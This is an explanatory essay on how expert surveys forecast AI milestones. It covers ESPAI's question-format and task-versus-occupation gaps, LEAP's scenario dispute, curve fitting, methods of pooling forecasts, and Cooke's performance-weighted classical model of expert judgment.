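One group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away (2043), while the other group, asked in a different format, put it 40 years away (2063). If the format didn't matter, both groups' answers would lie on roughly the same curve. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so it is very unlikely that one group just happened to contain more optimists.

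Grace and colleagues put the two dates 17 and 34 years away. These figures differ from the raw medians because they come from averaging the fitted curves, but the later date is still twice as far away as the earlier one. They found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The effect is large even compared with the disagreement among experts. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could take over the job of retail salesperson by 2043. About 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

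Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, a change that drew a lot of attention. The gap between the two formats in 2023 was larger, at 17 years. Grace and colleagues still found a clear drop when they compared only the fixed-probabilities respondents in both years. Surveys can still detect whether dates are moving with a format that makes every date too early, as long as the error stays about the same from one survey to the next.

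### Tasks or occupations

ESPAI also asks some respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, with machines doing the work better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation is feasible rather than whether it has been adopted.

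An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents gave very different dates for the two.

| | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| Combined forecast, 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Combined forecast, 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
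| Median answer for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap between the 50% dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. They suggest it may come from the wording, from respondents seeing tasks and occupations as less closely connected, or from other differences between the two blocks of questions.

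One such difference is that only people who answered the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL forecast reached 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast was slightly above 50%. If respondents regarded both milestones as the same event, they would have to give at least a 60% chance of a major disruption by 2051, and few people are that pessimistic.

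The other difference is that respondents in the FAOL block forecast the automation of individual occupations first. They start with truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and forecast that too. They give dates for all occupations only after this.

A respondent may therefore have just written "100 years" next to "priest". That number could be an anchor, but it is also relevant, because all occupations are automated only when the last one is. If she hadn't thought of priests when considering "every task", her FAOL date is the better-considered one and her HLMI date would be too early. But she may have picked an occupation that people want humans to do, even though respondents were told to set that preference aside, in which case her late date would have little to do with what machines can do.

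A third type of question gives a date closer to the one for HLMI than to the one for FAOL. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. For example, a researcher who thinks her area has covered a third of the distance in ten years has 20 years to go at that pace. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But each extrapolation covers only one area, while HLMI requires human-level performance in all of them, including the slowest. HLMI could therefore be much more than 19 years away even if a typical area is not.

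Swapping the question blocks would test whether the preceding questions contribute to the gap. Some respondents would forecast when the four occupations and the last occupation would be automated, then answer the HLMI question. Others would answer the FAOL question without any preceding questions. If the gap changed with the preceding questions, the words "task" and "occupation" would matter less than they seem to.

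### Do the years in the question act as anchors?

A respondent who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take these as the dates the organisers find plausible. If she expected HLMI in 15 years, the 40 might move her answer later. If she expected it in 150 years, all three numbers should move her answer earlier.

The FAOL answers allow a rough check of whether the listed years (10, 20 and 50) pulled forecasts towards themselves. Most people expected FAOL to take longer than 50 years, so such a pull should have made forecasts earlier in the fixed-years format than in the fixed-probabilities format. They were later: the fixed-years group gave a median 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years, compared with about 23% for the fixed-probabilities group. The second figure comes from drawing a straight line between that group's median answers of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance.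 The listed years therefore probably aren't the main reason for the difference between formats, though they may have some effect.

Insufficient adjustment from an unwritten anchor would explain the direction better. No machine can do every task today, so the fixed-years group may start from 0% and not raise it enough, which makes their forecasts too late. The fixed-probabilities group may start from the present and not move far enough into the future, which makes their forecasts too early.

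However, another of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations suggests that fixed-years forecasts should be earlier, whereas ESPAI's were later. One group gave 10% and 90% quantiles for uncertain quantities, and their 80% ranges contained the true value only 52% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical answers and judged the odds that each was above the true value. Events to which they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so their probabilities were too close to 50%. In a timeline survey, a similar pull towards 50% would raise the probabilities people give for early years, which would make their forecasts earlier.

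Some explanations don't involve anchoring. Asking when there will be a 50% chance of FAOL suggests that there is such a year, and a sceptic has to give a huge number or write "never" to disagree. In the fixed-years format, she can write 0%. At least 15% of respondents did so for FAOL even at 50 years. Round numbers and "fifty-fifty" answers also affect the two formats differently.

ESPAI can't separate these explanations because its two formats differ in all these ways at once. A survey could isolate the effect of the listed years by changing only those years. One random group would give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, and another for 20, 50 and 100. If the two groups gave different probabilities for 20 years, the other listed years would be the likely cause.

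Background figures can be anchors too. Murphy and colleagues told LEAP panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of working hours in the United States, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. With the newer baseline, panellists would have forecast 37% if they had reasoned that use would grow ninefold, but would have stayed at 18% if they had pictured work in 2030 directly. All the panellists saw the same baseline, so nobody can tell how much it affected their forecasts. The same is true of an outdated revenue figure in AI Digest's survey.

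### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Descriptions can set a starting point even if they contain few numbers. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, gave panellists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Panellists had no option with less progress than this.

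Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that the survey's slow scenario described very high capabilities for a lowest option and could anchor the answers. She would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. In a later comment, she put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. She noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032, but their question describes a more capable robot than the slow scenario does.

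The floor no longer looks high for software. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Newer models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But a scenario that turns out to be realistic may still have influenced the people who read it.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. He said panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. He also said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, that other LEAP questions allowed for very little progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

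Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers didn't suggest a problem. He said that if panellists had thought the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, they would have given it much more weight than the 28% it received. Bouchard replied that measuring the effect of a question's wording requires more than one version of the question, just as a drug trial needs a control group. She is right, because an anchor that made panellists expect more progress would also have lowered the weight on the slow scenario, so a low figure can't rule out anchoring. Murphy said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording.

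The "best matching" rule partly solves the problem by giving sceptics an answer, but the 28% then combines people who expect the slow scenario with people who expect almost no progress. The first version of the LEAP report described the slow scenario as one in which progress plateaus near current levels, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements the scenario lists.

The report also misstated what the experts had forecast. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert was therefore predicting that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", not giving a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

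In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed how an expert's probability for a scenario can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If she instead forecasts a 23% share with the same view of the panel, she must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The two numbers always match only if she expects the whole panel to choose correctly.

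Many panellists may not have noticed the distinction. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one forecaster who had answered it later admitted misreading it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now gives the figures as expected shares of panellists. The correction fixes the description of the question, but readers still can't tell how many people answered it as written.

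The LEAP team chose the odd format so that it could score the forecasts. Reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, said the error had no large effect on the main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a second question for scoring, so that the scored question doesn't also have to measure what experts think about AI.

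LEAP's 2026 question on artificial general intelligence is clearer in this respect because it asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system exists. The answer still depends on what the expert thinks of the panel.

### Do ranges protect against these effects?

Everyone who answered ESPAI's timeline questions gave three points on a curve, so the shifts of 20 and 70 years occurred even though the survey already collected ranges or something close to them. Respondents given different question formats still reached different answers after thinking about early and late dates.

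A range can still limit the harm to readers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers for HLMI give an 80% range from 2028 to 2073, which includes the fixed-years group's 50% date of 2063. Someone who planned for the whole range would be less surprised by 2063 than someone who had read only the fixed-probabilities group's 50% date of 2043.

For tasks and occupations, even the range isn't enough. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities format give these ranges:

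| Milestone | 80% range | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2028 to 2073 | 2043 |
| FAOL | 2063 to 2123 | 2093 |

The ranges overlap by only ten years, and each 50% date lies outside the other range. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, no date for it can be near the middle of both ranges.

A respondent's range is too narrow to cover the effect of wording because it describes her uncertainty about AI, while the wording affects how she turns her beliefs into numbers. She sees only one version of the question, so she can't allow for how she would have answered another. Doubling every range might not help, since even a very wide range can miss on one side if it is built around the wrong starting point. If the survey used several question formats, an analyst can capture some of this uncertainty by merging the answers into one curve.

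Asking the same person in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from confusion. The laundry researcher gave 2038 for a 50% chance and 2050 for a 90% chance, which implies about 67% by 2043 if she spreads her probability evenly between those years. If she then says the chance by 2043 is 40%, the people running the survey could show her both answers and ask which she wants to keep.

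## How do thousands of ranges become one headline date?

ESPAI's best-known result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, comes from an average and need not match any one person's answer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

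Half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so their raw answers can't be averaged directly. Converting each person's answers into a curve gives everyone a probability for every year, which can then be averaged. Curves also allow comparisons between surveys, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the next one.

### Fitting a curve to three points

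Suppose the laundry researcher also answers the HLMI question. She gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which are the median answers in that format. If she had written "2043" instead of 20, Grace and colleagues would have subtracted 2023. They entered "never" as 100 million years. That number is arbitrary, but their results don't depend on its exact value, because a curve that rises that late adds almost nothing in any year readers care about.

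One of the gamma distribution's two parameters sets the curve's shape, and the other stretches it along the time axis. The ratio of her 50% answer to her 10% answer, which is 4, determines the shape. The 50% answer then determines the stretch, which leaves nothing to adjust for the 90% answer. This curve reaches 90% after about 53 years. She said 50, so the fit is good, but only because her third answer happens to be close to the curve that her first two determined.

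Now suppose she thinks the last few tasks could take very long to automate, and gives 150 years for 90%. The curve through her first two points puts the chance by then at 99.95%. No gamma curve passes through all three points, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. Grace and colleagues minimised the squared error,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i-\hat p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the respondent gave and $\hat p_i$ is the curve's probability for the same year.

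The 99.95% is acceptable under this rule because a probability can't exceed 100%, so overshooting a stated 90% adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, however late the date. Changing the curve to fit the third answer better would add more error than that at the other two points.

Adamczewski found a real case like this when he reanalysed the 2023 data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. In the worst fits, the point that the curve fitted badly was always the 10% or the 90% point. This is expected when the fitting rule caps the penalty for overshooting 90% or undershooting 10%.

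He recommends the log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[p_i\log \hat p_i+(1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right].$$

This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100%. A curve that gives 99.98% for a stated 90% adds about 26 times as much to the penalty as one that gives 60% for a stated 50%, although both miss by about ten percentage points. Squared error is about the same for both.

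Adamczewski estimates that minimizing squared error gives an extremely poor fit for more than 15% of the responses. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he used the log loss instead, or when he replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. (His curve-fitting method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.) He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

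Part of the reason is probably that the published method averages percentages, and a change from 90% to 99.98% is enormous in odds but small in percentage points. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in a given year, the average is only 1.5 points too high. The bad fits misrepresent some individual respondents, but they aren't a good reason to distrust the 2047 date.

### Mean, median and odds

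The choice of average matters much more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, which is the linear pool with equal weights. Another option is to average the years at which people reach a given probability, but with ESPAI's data the mean of those years is useless. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three answers of "never" among the fewer than 400 people who gave years would be enough to produce a mean that large.

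Adamczewski used the median, which gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He suspected this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. The basic argument is that an expert gives at least a 50% chance by 2060 if and only if her 50% year is 2060 or earlier, so counting experts by probability or by year gives the same total.

The mean and the median differ most when experts are split, as they are about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of probabilities near 0% and another near 100%. If six of ten experts give 3% and the other four give 97%, the mean is 41% and the median is 3%. If two of the six then switch to 97%, the mean rises to 59% and the median jumps to 97%. A median curve can therefore climb steeply while the experts are still sharply divided, which makes the group look more certain than it is.

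The mean has the opposite problem. If 19% of the experts put the probability near zero for the next few centuries, the mean can't reach 80% in that time until the rest are almost certain. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median is the same whether the most sceptical fifth say 2200 or never.

Some forecasters prefer to average odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the geometric mean of odds for $n$ experts is

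$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The analyst then converts the result back to a probability. The first two rows below are Adamczewski's example. The last two add a third expert, because the mean and median of two numbers are always the same.

| Experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
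| 1%, 10% and 40% | 17% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10% and 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

An expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% is making a far stronger claim, but only the geometric mean of odds changes much as a result. That is useful if she has good reasons, but people who give narrow ranges are often overconfident, and in that case the method gives the least reliable experts the most influence.

The method fails on ESPAI's data anyway, because some answers are 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single one makes the pooled probability 0% whatever the other respondents think. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If a group contains both, the calculation is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

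Answers of 0% and 100% are common. At least half of the people who gave a probability of FAOL within ten years said 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople said 100% for 50 years ahead. The same problem arises for respondents who never gave either number, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't distinguish them from those values. The rounding is also asymmetric, since a computer can store a probability of $10^{-18}$ but stores $1-10^{-18}$ as exactly 1.

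An analyst can replace extreme answers with milder ones, but must choose how mild. Suppose nine experts say 20% and one says 0%. Replacing the 0% with 1% gives a pooled probability of 15%, while replacing it with one in a million gives 7%. Adamczewski considers this choice too subjective for a headline result. He found that ESPAI's plain mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when everything below 10% counts as 10% and everything above 90% counts as 90%. But he thinks this discards too much information, since the survey asks half of the respondents for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

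### One date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski also merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
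| Both merged, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in his rerun.)

The merged forecast uses the same survey as the well-known 2047 date but puts the 50% date 26 years later. Its 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Merging two groups can't by itself make the date earlier than both, so the change must come from replacing the mean with the median. The median also shortens the time between the 20% and 80% dates to 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI and nearly 800 for FAOL.

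That narrowing is a reason for caution, because individual experts' ranges are probably too narrow already. Adamczewski says he chose the median only because it works the same way for years and probabilities. He rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

He is more confident about merging the questions, though still only moderately. His argument is partly about how people use the two results. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both. If readers will remember only one number anyway, he would rather give them one that uses all the answers.

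The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports both dates, but it wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. It also gives 2047 as the survey's "median" for HLMI. That is the year in which the mean of the curves reaches 50%, but a reader could easily take it for the middle answer. The middle answer for a 50% chance is 2043 or 2063, depending on the question format.

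Merging makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, since there is then no obvious reason to prefer one wording. But if some respondents were thinking of different events, 2073 doesn't estimate the date of either. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot. That's fair, although those two formats describe the milestone in identical words. Weighting HLMI and FAOL equally is also a choice. Weighting by the number of respondents would have given HLMI more than two thirds of the total and moved the result earlier.

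The same expert answers give a headline date of either 2047 or 2073, depending on the analysts' choices.

### Three kinds of spread

A headline date usually comes with a range or a shaded band, which can describe one of three things.

| Kind of spread | Example | If ten times as many experts answer |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's range | The laundry researcher's 2030 to 2050 | Her range stays the same |
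| Disagreement between experts | For automation by 2048, the middle half of experts give between 1% and 60% | The spread stays about the same |
| Sampling error of the average | An average of 35%, give or take 2 points | The error shrinks to about a third |

Grace and colleagues' charts of HLMI and FAOL show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. This band represents sampling error, or how much the curve would vary if they drew other random samples of similar researchers. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 only because the later survey had about four times as many participants, not because experts had started to agree.

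Among people who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the average was 34.7%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Although the answers varied widely, there were roughly 850 of them, so the average has a 95% sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. That error doesn't include anything that would shift all the answers together, such as the question's wording, or any difference between researchers who took part and those who didn't.

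Adamczewski replaces the confidence interval with shading over the middle half of the experts' curves. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the median probability is 20%, but a quarter of the experts give less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. For 2103, the median is 80%, and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He also tried shading the middle 95%, but it covered almost the whole chart.

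Even in this band, some of the distance between 1% and 60% comes from wording rather than disagreement, because the band mixes answers to two questions in two formats. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. The respondents didn't think they were far apart. In 2023, 44% of those asked said their view on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot".

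Another chart by Grace and colleagues shows the years when the average curve reaches 25% and 75% for each milestone. The interval between those years reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement among experts. A 20-year interval could come from experts who all give the same 20-year range, or from experts who are each certain of a different year.

Adamczewski advises against reporting a 50% year alone. In his summary, experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is better than a single date, but it leaves out how much the experts disagree, and a reader may well assume that most of them would accept both figures.

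### How LEAP pools its answers

LEAP reports the median expert for most questions. When panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, the institute takes the median of each across the panel. For example, for the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median 25% quantile was 9% and the median 50% quantile was 18%. Adamczewski's median of years pools forecasts in the same way, and both methods leave most of the disagreement between experts out of the resulting range.

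Murphy and colleagues use the mean for questions about scenarios because each panellist's percentages must add up to 100%, and the medians may not. For example, if three experts split 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%.

Murphy and colleagues also build pooled distributions that include both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement. Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let panellists express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and uncertainty within each expert's forecast for 49%. A chart of only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

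LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

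The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Forecasters with strong track records also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the 2050 date doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by then. Multiplying the probabilities by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058.

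These products are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 40%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the experts' own products are 36%, 16% and 45%, with a median of 36%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

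Comparing the LEAP date with ESPAI's 2047 also doesn't show that experts now expect AI later. ESPAI's milestone, HLMI, includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so LEAP's milestone is easier to reach in those respects. But ESPAI's date is conditional on science continuing without major disruption, and it doesn't depend on a panel's agreement. The surveys also asked different people and pooled their answers differently.

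### How current are the headline dates?

The spring figures appear to be the LEAP panel's latest on AGI, because its next two surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

Some forecasters have changed their views sharply since then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. They are a handful of people forecasting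 a narrower milestone, so their date doesn't show what LEAP's panel would say now, but their shift is a reason not to treat answers from May as current.

ESPAI's published dates are much older. The answers behind the 2047 date come from October 2023, and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated them as the latest from a large expert survey. Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, she described the results as "coming soon", but they don't seem to have appeared since.

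The headline date may move because the method changed, even if the experts' views did not. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds, and that code can run both his method and the original one. If the new report gives a merged median, readers should compare it with 2073, which was calculated the same way, and not with 2047. A new date of 2060, for example, would be 13 years earlier than 2073 but would look like a 13-year delay if compared with 2047.

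## Should better-calibrated experts count for more?

ESPAI's headline date weights all researchers equally, regardless of how often their ranges contain the truth. If the researchers also answered seed questions, an analyst could check their ranges against the known answers and give more weight to the better-calibrated researchers.

Giving more weight to better-calibrated experts is called performance weighting. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data. The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it in the 1990s for nuclear safety, where, as with AI timelines, experts had to give numerical estimates for events that nobody had observed.

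### From seed questions to weights

The model has six steps:

1. The analyst writes seed questions from the experts' field, usually ten or more, with answers that the experts don't know.
2. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the seed questions and for the target questions, such as the date of a laundry robot.
3. The three quantiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each bin.
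4. She turns the counts into a calibration score.
5. She works out an information score from how narrow the expert's distributions are.
6. She multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, then combines the target answers in a weighted linear pool.

A calibrated expert should find 5% of true values in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest, so $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If an expert answers $N$ seed questions and the observed shares are $s_1$ to $s_4$, the analyst calculates

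$$2N\,I(s;p) = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The statistic is zero if the shares match $p$ exactly, and it grows as they differ more from $p$. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share follows from the other three.

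Suppose two AI researchers give quantiles for ten test scores that labs will publish next year.

| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Hit rate of 90% ranges | 80% | 40% |
| Statistic | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |

For the second researcher, the sum is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.44, or about 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. A calibrated expert would do this badly about twice in a thousand tries. The first researcher missed twice instead of the expected once, but 0.83 is still the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin.

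For the information score, the analyst takes the smallest interval that includes every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin $k$ covers a share $r_k$ of this interval, the score for that question is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the expert's information score is the average over all the seeds. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the interval scores zero. Suppose the interval for a test score runs from 0 to 100. The first researcher's quantiles are 30, 50 and 70, so she scores 0.55. The second researcher's are 40, 50 and 60, which gives 1.15. Her range is half as wide and her score is about twice as high.

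If they do the same on every seed, the first researcher's product is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and the second's is about 0.002. The first gets 99.5% of the weight, although the second is twice as informative. If the first gives the laundry robot a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and the second gives it 80%, an equal-weight pool gives 50% and the weighted pool gives just over 20%.

The analyst usually also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below it. To choose the cut-off, she scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of the two scores. In this example, the second researcher's weight would probably fall from half a percent to zero.

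The calibration score depends on where the true values fall within the ranges, as well as how often the ranges contain them. If all ten true values fell between a researcher's 50% and 95% quantiles, every one of her 90% ranges would contain the true value, but her score would be 0.001, lower than that of the researcher who missed six times out of ten. The model heavily penalizes medians that are always too low, even if the ranges are wide enough to include the true values.

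### Does weighting improve the ranges?

Few experts do well on seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate across 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. In the larger collection of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that about three quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. A calibrated expert should score that low only about one time in twenty.

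Calibration also varies widely between experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the best calibration score in each of the 33 panels was typically 890,000 times the worst. Information scores vary far less, so an expert's weight depends mostly on calibration.

Performance weighting had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weighting in 32 of these 33 studies. But this comparison used the same seeds to set the weights and to test them, so a better test holds some seeds back. For a study with ten seeds, Colson and Cooke set the weights on eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, it scored higher in 42, which would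 happen by chance about once in five million tries if the two methods were equally good.

Performance weighting won on the product because its forecasts were narrower, despite a lower calibration score. On the held-out seeds, its calibration score averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weighting's information score was about double that of equal weighting when at least half of the seeds were used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling this score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

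For many decisions, a range half as wide is worth a slight loss of calibration. But the loss could be larger than it looks, because two held-out questions are a weak test of overprecision. A pool whose 90% ranges contained the answer only 60% of the time would still capture both answers 36% of the time. Averaging over many splits and studies helps, but the splits within a study reuse the same few seed questions.

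The success of performance weighting depends heavily on finding at least one good expert. In the 49 studies, it scored twice as high as equal weighting when it gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. In the earlier 33 studies, the size of its advantage wasn't correlated with the number of experts or the number of seed questions.

The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one group, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across groups. The cross-validation therefore supports the method more than it supports any particular set of weights.

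Cooke and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't split the seeds. They shuffled the experts' answers so that each imaginary expert received one real person's answer to the first seed, another's to the second, and so on. If real experts differed only by luck, their average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Equal weighting can be as good as weighting by calibration even if experts differ in skill. Ten or fifteen questions may measure skill too poorly for the weights to improve the pool, just as one game may not show which of two chess players is better.

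### Objections to the evidence and the score

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to test the model on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used the new pool to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, did the same with 40 studies and found that the model's score dropped considerably and it no longer clearly beat equal weighting. They questioned whether writing and checking seed questions was worth the cost.

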